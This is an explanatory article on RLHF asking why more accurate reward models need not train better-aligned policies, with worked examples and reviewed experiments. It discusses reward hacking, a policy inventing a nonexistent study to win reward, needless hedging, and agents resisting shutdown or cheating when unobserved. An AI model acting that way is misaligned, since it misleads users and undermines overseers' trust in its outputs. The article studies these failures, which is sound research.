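# Reward Accuracy and Alignment in Preference Learning: Why Better Estimates of a Preference Model Need Not Give Better-Aligned Behaviour

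## How do machines learn from human preferences, and what does accuracy measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it mainly for the language models behind chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people shown two answers can say which they prefer. RLHF uses many such choices to learn how to score outputs numerically, then trains the system to produce outputs that score well.

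The accuracy of the score and the alignment of the system are different quantities, measured at different stages of the pipeline. Accuracy is how well the score predicts human preferences, while alignment is roughly how well the trained system's behaviour matches what people want. A more accurate score and harder training to maximize it therefore need not produce better-aligned behaviour, although it is natural to expect that they would.

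### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with GPT-3, a language model that had only learned to continue text, and trained it to imitate answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Preference data are records of which of two outputs a rater chose for the same prompt.

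The team then fitted a reward model to the pairs. This was a second language model with its last layer changed to return a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm gradually adjusted the original model so that the reward model gave its answers higher numbers. The model being trained is called the policy, and it can be thought of as a probability distribution over possible outputs.

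Current practice is more elaborate, but the logic of the three steps has stayed the same. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference training as one component among several, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Language models now supply many of the comparisons in place of people, though nobody outside the leading developers knows the proportion.

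Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Answer A confidently but wrongly says that the two drugs do not interact and that they can take the usual dose. Answer B correctly says that they should probably ask a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and harm the kidneys in some people, and that the risk depends on age and health. Suppose also that a hundred raters with no medical training compare the two answers, and 73 of them choose A.

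To turn those votes into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every output a hidden strength, and an output's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a rater picks A. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and gaps of 2 and 3 give 88% and 95%. The hundred votes on ibuprofen therefore put A one point above B. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other outputs. This is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted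 their scores so that the policy's average score before training was zero.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its average penalty per label. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. On the ibuprofen votes, a model that puts the gap at 1 has an average penalty of 0.58, and one that puts it at 0.1 has 0.67. A model that puts the gap at 3 has an average penalty of 0.86, because it gave a low probability to the choices of the 27 dissenters. To minimize the penalty, the model therefore has to match the size of the raters' leaning as well as its direction.

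The model still learns only what raters tend to prefer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is the one raters liked better than the alternative they saw, and that it is often not the correct one. The ibuprofen score therefore reflects pharmacology only as far as the raters' votes did.

### What accuracy can and cannot reach

Accuracy is the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks as the raters do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally by assuming that an unknown true reward underlies people's preferences. Accuracy is then the share of pairs, drawn from a stated distribution, that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. In practice nobody can observe the true reward, so developers check the reward model against held-out labels, which are comparisons they kept out of its training.

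Accuracy depends heavily on whether a reward model is scored against the true gaps or against labels. A reward model that has learned the ibuprofen gap perfectly always predicts A, the likelier choice, and matches 73 of the hundred votes. No model could match more, because nothing about the two answers reveals which rater will dissent. If every pair in a test set splits 73 to 27, a perfect reward model is 73% accurate on single labels and 100% accurate against the underlying ranking.

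Real test sets mix easy pairs with near ties, and the ceiling on accuracy is the majority's share of raters, averaged across pairs. If raters split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 55 to 45 on the other half, the ceiling is 75%, and the near ties account for most of the shortfall. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who mislabel a pair more often the closer its two scores are. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model contradicted the noise-free ranking in 33.6% of 300,000 cases, so someone who knew every score exactly would have matched about 66% of the labels.

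The ceiling is harder to locate with human raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but the best accuracy a reward model could reach is a different quantity and may be higher. For example, if two raters each choose A over B 73% of the time, independently, they agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61), while a model that always predicts A matches either rater 73% of the time. If raters are interchangeable and judge independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% fits any ceiling from about 73% to about 84%. The ceiling is at the low end if all the disagreement comes from toss-up pairs, and at the high end if it is spread evenly over all pairs.

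Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the best held-out accuracy of reward models in practice at 60 to 75%, and add that the upper bounds for different kinds of preference data are still unknown. A model with 72% accuracy could therefore be predicting its raters almost as well as the data allow, or it could still have much room to improve.

Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks the outputs in each pair correctly, and ignores the size of the gap between their scores. The models that put the ibuprofen gap at 0.1, 1 and 3 therefore have identical accuracy, although only one of them describes the raters correctly. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are used to measure it. Outputs from the policy being trained are on-policy, and outputs from elsewhere, such as those written by other models for a public benchmark, are off-policy. During reinforcement learning, the reward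 model scores only on-policy outputs, on the training prompts. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when those outputs or prompts differ much from the benchmark's.

### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model is fixed, its score becomes the proxy reward, the number that training maximizes in place of the true reward that nobody can observe. The usual objective is

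average proxy reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. To estimate it, developers sample outputs from the trained policy, divide each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the starting policy writes sensible text and the reward model learned its scores from sensible text. Far from the starting policy, the scores become unreliable and overoptimization begins, meaning that further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward.

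This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting policy gives A and B equally often, and A scores 1 while B scores 0. At β = 1, the trained policy answers A 73% of the time, which happens to match the raters' own split, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.11 nats. At β = 0.5, it answers A 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, it answers A more than 99.99% of the time, with a divergence of about 0.69 nats. The policy then almost always answers A even though 27% of raters preferred B, and this happens without any error in the reward model.

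Best-of-n sampling also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. It draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. With four draws from the starting policy, the user gets answer A unless all four are B, so 15 times in 16. Gao and colleagues compute the distance this moves the output distribution as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is exact when no two outputs tie. The distance grows slowly, from 0.64 nats for n = 4 to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

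A third route drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, inverts the exact solution to express the reward in terms of its best policy. An output's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable that policy makes it than the starting policy did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. The resulting loss depends only on the output probabilities under the two policies, so developers can minimize it directly on the preference data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty still enters implicitly, through the comparison with the starting policy.

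If A and B were the only possible answers, DPO on the hundred votes would produce exactly the percentages above. With realistic outputs, the routes can give different results because DPO in its basic form is off-policy. It learns from existing pairs, often written by other models, and does not use judgments of what the policy writes now.

Reinforcement learning often trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate, at each point in the text, the proxy reward still to come. PPO, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, does this because the reward model scores only complete answers, and that score doesn't show which of several hundred words earned it. Before the first word of the ibuprofen answer, the correct estimate is 0.5 (ignoring the KL penalty), since A and B are equally likely. If the policy then writes A and scores 1, the score is 0.5 above the estimate, and training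 makes those words more probable. B scores 0.5 below the estimate, so it becomes less probable. Other algorithms don't use a value function. GRPO, for instance, compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

A good value function makes training steadier and faster, but it only predicts the reward model's score and has no independent information about what people want. A perfect one would predict a high score as soon as the answer opened with "Yes". This is easy to miss because of the word "value". Lambert warns that it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two.

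### Four things called "doing well"

Lambert and Calandra describe reward model training, policy training and final evaluation as numerically decoupled, meaning that progress in one does not mathematically guarantee progress in another. Engineers nevertheless commonly take rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. The purpose that the evaluation is supposed to serve is a fourth quantity to keep separate, and each of the four can diverge from the others on the ibuprofen question.

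Held-out accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with most raters on a set of response pairs that weren't used to train it. If most raters prefer response A to response B, the model is correct on that pair when it ranks A above B. This accuracy can be measured before any policy has been trained on the reward model.

A policy's proxy reward depends on which answers the policy gives. In the example, it starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 if the policy always gives answer A, but it can go higher. Suppose training turns up an answer C that is as confident as A, but also claims that clinical trials have confirmed the combination to be safe and cites a study that does not exist. The reward model's training data included no invented references, but it did include real ones, which raters liked, and the model gives C a score of 3. If the policy now always gives C, its proxy reward is six times its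 starting value. The reward model's held-out accuracy is unchanged, because C is not in the test set.

We can only find out whether raters approve of what the policy now writes by showing it to them. C scores two points higher than A, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88% of raters will prefer C. But many of them might look for the study, fail to find it, and choose A, so that C wins only 40% of the time. The prediction can fail because the raters originally voted on answers that nobody had optimized against the score, whereas C was produced because it scores well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues word as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

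Raters can also keep approving of a policy's answers while those answers serve users less well. If we leave out C and compare a policy that always answers A with the starting policy, which gave A and B equally often, raters prefer the trained policy about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. But the share of correct answers falls from one half to zero. The user intended to get pain relief that would not damage their kidneys, which only B offers. That intent is distinct from what a rater approves of on reading two answers. Ouyang and colleagues, who measured success mainly by their contractors' preferences, acknowledged a version of this gap, because the contractors had not written the prompts and could infer something different from what the user intended.

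## Why expect better reward estimation to produce better aligned behaviour?

In most conversations, unlike in the ibuprofen example, accuracy, reward, approval and intent probably correlate. A reward model that predicts raters' preferences well tends to give high scores to answers they would like, and raters mostly like answers that help. On this view, most alignment failures are estimation errors, which better estimation should remove.

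### The argument and its four steps

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this view into a research programme. They define the alignment problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and they divide it into learning a reward model of what to achieve and using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. Their first assumption is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". If that holds, they argue, a class of failures should disappear, including agents that stop users from switching them off and agents that cheat when nobody is watching, because a correct reward function would not reward such behaviour. They therefore present reward modelling as a "one-stop solution" for these failures.

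Leike and colleagues justify the ambition with a short existence proof. Suppose the set of all complete records of behaviour that count as aligned is not empty. Then there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while its record belongs to the set, and any policy that maximizes this reward behaves in an aligned way with probability 1. So a suitable reward function exists whenever aligned behaviour is possible. The proof needs a reward function that recognizes aligned behaviour without error and a policy that maximizes it perfectly, and it gives no guarantee for a reward model that is 90% accurate. Leike and colleagues list questions the proof leaves open, such as whether a model can learn the function from a realistic amount of data, and warn that their programme might fail.

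Developers state the idea more briefly. *Llama 2* (2023) describes reward model accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the final performance of Llama 2-Chat. It adds that, other things being equal, a better reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement for Llama 2-Chat". *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy, which is still the main metric in new benchmarks. OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), which explained why the company had just withdrawn an update, says, "Having better and more comprehensive reward signals produces better models for ChatGPT", though it adds that each signal "has its quirks".

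To get from accurate estimates to aligned behaviour, the argument needs four steps:

- (a) A reward model that ranks test pairs accurately also ranks accurately the outputs that the policy will produce.
- (b) A policy that scores higher on an accurate reward model does better by the raters' standard.
- (c) The raters' standard tracks intent, so what raters approve of is mostly what users want.
- (d) A policy trained on that standard comes to act on it, including in situations that training did not cover.

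The word "aligned" changes meaning between (b) and (c). Up to (b), a more aligned policy is one whose answers raters prefer, but from (c) onwards it is one that does what people intend. The policy that always tells people to take ibuprofen is more aligned in the first sense and less aligned in the second.

Ouyang and colleagues first say that they want models to act in accordance with users' intentions, then within a few paragraphs adopt their contractors' preference ratings as the main metric. They do this fairly openly, and write elsewhere that the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. OpenAI also changed the standard it gave contractors. When collecting training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations it told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, because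 that was what the researchers really cared about.

### The case for each step

The obvious objection to (a) is that a reward model learns from one set of outputs and then has to score another. Leike and colleagues recognize this, and propose that people keep giving feedback while the agent trains, to correct loopholes as the agent finds them. Meta did something similar with Llama 2, collecting preference data in batches, training better reward models as the batches came in, and using each new version of the chatbot to write answers for the next round of comparisons. The policy's current outputs then keep entering the reward model's training data, and accuracy on recent test pairs is better evidence of how well the reward model scores the outputs the policy now produces.

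Reward models also make most of their mistakes on pairs of nearly equal answers, where choosing the worse one does little harm. Meta's helpfulness model was right on only 63% of the held-out helpfulness comparisons overall, but it was right on 81% of the pairs in which the rater had called one answer significantly better, and on 55% of those in which the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure. Meta's researchers argue that accuracy on the distinct pairs matters most. As a check on (b), they also scored their policies with a second reward model trained on more varied data, and saw no sign that the first had diverged from human preferences.

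The best argument for (c) is the second assumption of the reward-modelling programme, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. A reader can recognize a good novel without being able to write one. People who cannot evaluate an answer unaided might be able to with help, so Leike and colleagues suggest training assistants for this, using the same method on easier tasks. An assistant that looked up drug interactions would probably have changed most of the 73 votes for answer A. Leike and colleagues say it is an open question whether small errors in the assistants grow into larger ones in the systems they help to train.

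The main argument for (d) is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a policy that earns reward for serving people should learn to serve them. Leike and colleagues add that capable agents may already have concepts such as cooperation and fairness, which would make users' intentions easier to convey. But they also describe a "reward-result gap", in which an agent with a correct reward function still behaves badly because it explored too little or its training stalled.

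The strongest version of the argument relies on repeated correction, in which developers find where the reward model is wrong, collect better data there and train again. Leike and colleagues hold that even the exploitation of a faulty reward function is "in principle solvable by improving the reward model", but they say that whether this works in practice is possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

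### Evidence from trained policies

The best-known supporting evidence is the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of good answers. Some of this gain came from imitating the contractors' demonstrations. But they also preferred InstructGPT in 73% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, so training on preferences added a good deal. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

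This is good evidence that training on a learned reward can satisfy raters. But Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of a single size and did not compare policies trained on better and worse ones, so their results don't show that a more accurate reward model satisfies raters better.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Elephant in the Room*. They took HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, and had GPT-4 judge every pair four times. They discarded pairs on which GPT-4 split evenly and pairs with a toxic chosen answer, identical answers or an empty answer. In 29% of the training pairs they kept, GPT-4 preferred the answer the original rater had rejected. Accuracy on the cleaned data therefore seems to measure agreement with GPT-4 more than with the original raters.

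They then used each of four reward models, all with about 7 billion parameters, to train the same starting policy, Alpaca-7B, with identical settings. Three postgraduates and, separately, GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Reward model | Accuracy on mixed test set | Human judges: win / lose | GPT-4: win / lose |
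|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% / 25% | 56% / 33% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% / 22% | 62% / 30% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% / 8% | 78% / 22% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% / 2% | 79% / 16% |

The argument predicts this order, and the human judgments make it hard to dismiss as GPT-4 agreeing with itself. But the gains in wins are far from proportional to the gains in accuracy. Moving from Ziya to Pythia adds 2 points of accuracy and 22 points of human-judged wins, while moving from Pythia to Starling adds 6 points of accuracy and no wins, although losses fall. On the RewardBench leaderboard's average, Ziya scores slightly higher than Pythia, so the order depends on the test set.

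The Beaver result is the strangest, because the reward model did worse than chance but the policy trained with it won twice as often as it lost. Alpaca-7B may have been good enough to beat many of the dataset's answers before this training. The comparison leaves out Alpaca-7B without this training, so it cannot show how much each reward model helped, or whether Beaver made the policy worse.

A higher average reward during training did not mean a better policy. The average was highest with Beaver, which produced the worst policy, and lowest with Starling, which produced the best. Liu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models are the cause. A simpler explanation is that each reward model has its own arbitrary zero, so comparing average rewards across reward models doesn't show which training run went better.

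Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with two other methods. A technique that ranks existing answers by reward and imitates the ranking worked better with a 34-billion-parameter reward model than with a 1.4-billion-parameter one. DPO produced better policies from the cleaned data than from the original. But the DPO test used the 34-billion-parameter reward model as its judge. That model agreed with the cleaned labels 80% of the time, so it was likely to favour policies trained on them.

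Four reward models are too few to estimate a correlation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. To test whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models select answers, they drew 16 answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter model on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and took the answer each reward model scored highest. The correlation between benchmark score and the average quality of the selected answers was 0.87, so benchmark scores account for about three quarters of the variation in that quality between reward models.

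This strongly supports (a) and (b), in the setting where they are easiest to satisfy. Best-of-n, like accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores. Choosing the best of 16 also moves the output distribution by only about 1.8 nats, so the reward model only scores answers close to those the starting policy writes. The researchers also picked a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many right that there was little left to choose between.

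Benchmark scores were much less closely related to policy performance when the researchers trained policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had matching training prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but all nine produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Very bad reward models, which the researchers had made by training on reversed preferences, did produce worse policies, and the policy trained on the worst one fell to 38. The most accurate reward model scored 72.9 on the benchmark but came from a different family. It was the best of the 17 at picking from 16 answers, yet the policy trained on it reached only 54.5.

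Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. While building the models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's team similarly found that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically gave poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily give the best. But in *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on RewardBench.

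The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the first two steps. Replacing a bad reward model with a decent one helps, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data also delay overoptimization. However, improving an already decent reward model may not help.

### How much of this is evidence about intent?

Most of these experiments measure success by what judges prefer or by whether an answer is correct. Correctness is a reasonable stand-in for intent when someone asks a mathematics question, since they presumably want the right answer. RewardBench 2 therefore covers tasks on which (c) is nearly true by construction, and we can learn little from it about advice or conversation, where correctness and intent can differ.

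Ouyang and colleagues also measured a few things besides preference. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. So the contractors' standard did track truth to some extent. Only the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which contractors preferred to the full GPT-3, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size.

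InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a reward model that scored 95% on RewardBench. The training raised the model's score on ArenaHard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult requests, from 72 to 90. But its score on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 66 to 46. The team attributes the drop mainly to an overlap between the training prompts and the test prompts, and adds that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict instructions. The model's score on a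 second instruction-following test rose slightly, so the decline was not general. Still, a word limit is about as plain a statement of intent as a user can give, and the model got worse at following instructions of this kind even though its reward model was highly accurate.

In a later stage, NVIDIA combined the reward model's score with the program's check, and instruction-following recovered with only a small loss on ArenaHard. Using the check alone had made the answers worse by human standards, since a badly written summary still passes if it is short enough. Adding a signal for something the raters had neglected helped more here than predicting the raters' judgments better could have, which fits OpenAI's phrase about "more comprehensive" signals.

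Intent also varies between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of answers that are both good by general standards, but only one meets a particular user's needs. Human checkers gave the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but about 1.5 for meeting those needs. The best reward model picked the right answer 76% of the time in its strongest subject area. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because the models had no information about the user in this test. However, an ordinary reward model also lacks that information when it scores a policy's answers.

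None of these experiments tests (d). Judges compared answers to prompts much like those in training, and on such prompts a policy that has learned to serve users may write the same answers as one that has learned to produce whatever graders reward. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. This shows that the learned behaviour extends to new subjects, but either kind of policy could do that. An experiment can distinguish the two only in situations where pleasing the grader and serving the user require different actions.

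## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Malik and colleagues found that reward models with quite different accuracy could train almost equally good policies. Two failures could produce a result like this. A reward model might rank benchmark answers well but the policy's own answers badly, which would break step (a). Or it might rank the policy's answers well but give the training algorithm too little to learn from, which would break step (b).

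### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality or completeness, and were built on Longformer, a model designed for long texts. They were trained for different numbers of steps, which gave accuracies of 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model somewhere in the middle of the accuracy range.

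The experiment used one dataset with 3,853 training examples and a single reward model architecture. A more serious weakness is that the policies were scored by other reward models that were only 70 to 78% accurate. This was hardly better than the most accurate reward models under test, so scoring errors may explain some of the paradox. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models led to overfitting. They also noticed that on two of the three tasks, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, which fits a later explanation better than overfitting.

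Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled but wholly synthetic test. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward, a fixed reward model that stands in for human raters, and the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, they measured the improvement from training a policy on the proxy as a fraction of the improvement from training on the gold reward.

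Accuracy predicted this fairly well. Its rank correlation with the outcome, which would be 1 if the reward models were in the same order on both, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations this high, but they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

They calculated how accuracy would affect the gold reward if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. An output scoring 2 points above average on the proxy would, on average, be about 0.2 points above average on the gold reward at 60% accuracy, 1 point at 75%, and about 1.8 points at 90%. The actual reward models included outliers that didn't fit this relationship, so their errors were probably not just random noise.

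### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues explain how a reward model can rank everything correctly and still be a bad teacher. Their explanation relies on reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the outputs a policy is likely to produce. For a given prompt,

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

where both averages are over the policy's own outputs. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the policy. Variance therefore depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy ignores.

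Suppose a policy answers the ibuprofen question with A or B 49.5% of the time each, and 1% of the time with answer D, which tells the user to double both doses. Suppose also that the true reward puts the correct answer B first, A second and D last. Two reward models score the answers as follows:

| | B (correct) | A (wrong) | D (dangerous) | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
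| Model X | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.04 |
| Model Y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.99 |

PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. In the simplest case, the policy stores a separate number, called a logit, for each output, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training then changes each logit at a rate equal to the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward.

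With model X, the policy's average score is already 0.97. The logit of B rises at a rate of 0.015 and that of A at 0.005, so B gains on A slowly. With model Y, the average is 0, so the logit of B rises at 0.495 and that of A falls at the same rate. The policy therefore starts to move from A to B about a hundred times faster with model Y, even though only Y makes a ranking mistake. That mistake, which is about D, does little damage because D is rare and scores below average as soon as the policy improves.

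Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies that write text one token at a time, as language models do. The time the average reward takes to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. This holds for both the training reward and the true reward. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small at the start, but the gradient might still have grown quickly once training began. The new proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too, so the objective is nearly flat for some distance around the starting point.

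A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The accurate model ranks all outputs correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one scores a single good output far above the rest, which it ranks incorrectly. How quickly it raises the true reward depends on how often the starting policy already writes that output.

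This theorem shows that such reward models exist, but not how common they are. Its proof also assumes a separate logit for every output, exact gradients and very small training steps. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy well and others badly, so the theorem does not imply that accurate reward models are bad for training.

Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but this is unlikely to help much. Developers estimate the gradient from a sample of outputs. If the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, and larger scores amplify the noise along with the gradient. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

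Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another, as they prove in their third theorem. For example, a reward model might give clearly different scores to a weak policy's clumsy answers but almost the same score to all of a strong policy's polished ones. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot show this.

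Developers already use the same principle to choose training prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy almost always or almost never gets right, or that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) supports this by proving that, for a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. But the improvement is in the reward used for training, which helps people only if that reward is roughly right.

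### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues then tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. They made a sixth reward model by moving the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their ranking. All scores were normalized to the same scale to make the variances comparable.

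| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

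Step (a) clearly fails for the reward model trained only on off-policy pairs. Of the five trained models, it had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers, at 0.762, and the lowest on the policy's own answers, at 0.587. Anyone choosing among the five by off-policy accuracy would have picked the model that was least accurate on the answers it would score during training. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

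The researchers trained the policy with each reward model and measured how much the gold reward rose over one epoch (one pass through the training prompts). This increase had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.940.

The negative correlations are weak evidence that accuracy does harm, because they come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate but to train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship can vary with the choice of reward models. The published rank correlations imply that, without that one model, the rank correlation between on-policy accuracy and the rise in gold reward would be about 0.6. However, the five remaining models, which were trained, rank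 in the same order by on-policy accuracy as by variance. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy without variance is not enough, but we cannot tell from it how much each contributed among the trained models.

For the first couple of epochs, training on some proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This fits the table, where the gold reward has a lower variance than any of the five trained models. With longer training, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

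High reward variance is not enough to train a better policy either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. But because it was inaccurate, the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. The most accurate reward model did not always give the best results either, and which model did depended on the policy being trained.

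### Whose outputs should the test contain?

Testing reward models on the policy's own outputs may not be enough to fix the problem with off-policy accuracy, because the policy changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this change may keep developers from ever reaching the best policy, however many comparisons of earlier outputs they collect. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly has to make errors somewhere. Its training finds the best compromise for the outputs in its data, but that compromise may be a bad one for the outputs that a later version of the policy writes.

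Wen and colleagues found less benefit from on-policy testing than this argument suggests. When they built test sets from the answers of the model they were going to optimize, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the outcome for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. With RewardBench's original mixture of answers, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.61. Wen's ten reward models all learned from the same pairs with different amounts of label noise, so a model that was accurate on one kind of answer was probably accurate on the other. Razin and colleagues deliberately varied where the pairs came from, and in that situation the two accuracies differ.

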